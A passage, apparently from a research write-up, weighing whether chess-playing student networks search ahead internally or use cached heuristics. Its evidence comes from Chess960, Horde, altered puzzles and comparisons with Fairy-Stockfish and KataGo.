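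The results on chess positions with familiar rules but unfamiliar statistics fit both cached heuristics and limited look-ahead. A student that relies on stored openings should repeat its usual pawn moves in Chess960, but so might one that looks a few moves ahead, because opening mistakes rarely have visible consequences that soon. An extra queen in the corner of a puzzle may also leave both a familiar tactical pattern and a short line of play intact. The bishop blunder is more informative because a network that reliably looked three moves ahead and evaluated the resulting position correctly would have avoided it. The largest student therefore either doesn't look ahead reliably or sometimes misjudges the positions it reaches.

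Winning games is partly a test of whether a method can handle problems that need more steps, but the result also depends on game history, labels and evaluation. Horde tests a new goal but also changes the board, so we can't tell which change caused the student's losses. Fairy-Stockfish can play Horde once a programmer supplies the rules and the goal, as predicted for an explicit planner.

A student that searches should do well on unfamiliar boards only if its evaluations are accurate there or it can search far enough to correct them. KataGo uses the exact rules of Go, so it can predict the board after any sequence of moves, but it still loses when it can't search far enough to correct a bad evaluation. Any search inside a student would also depend on learned evaluations, so a student that fails on unfamiliar boards may still be searching internally but using a shortcut to evaluate the positions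 it reaches.
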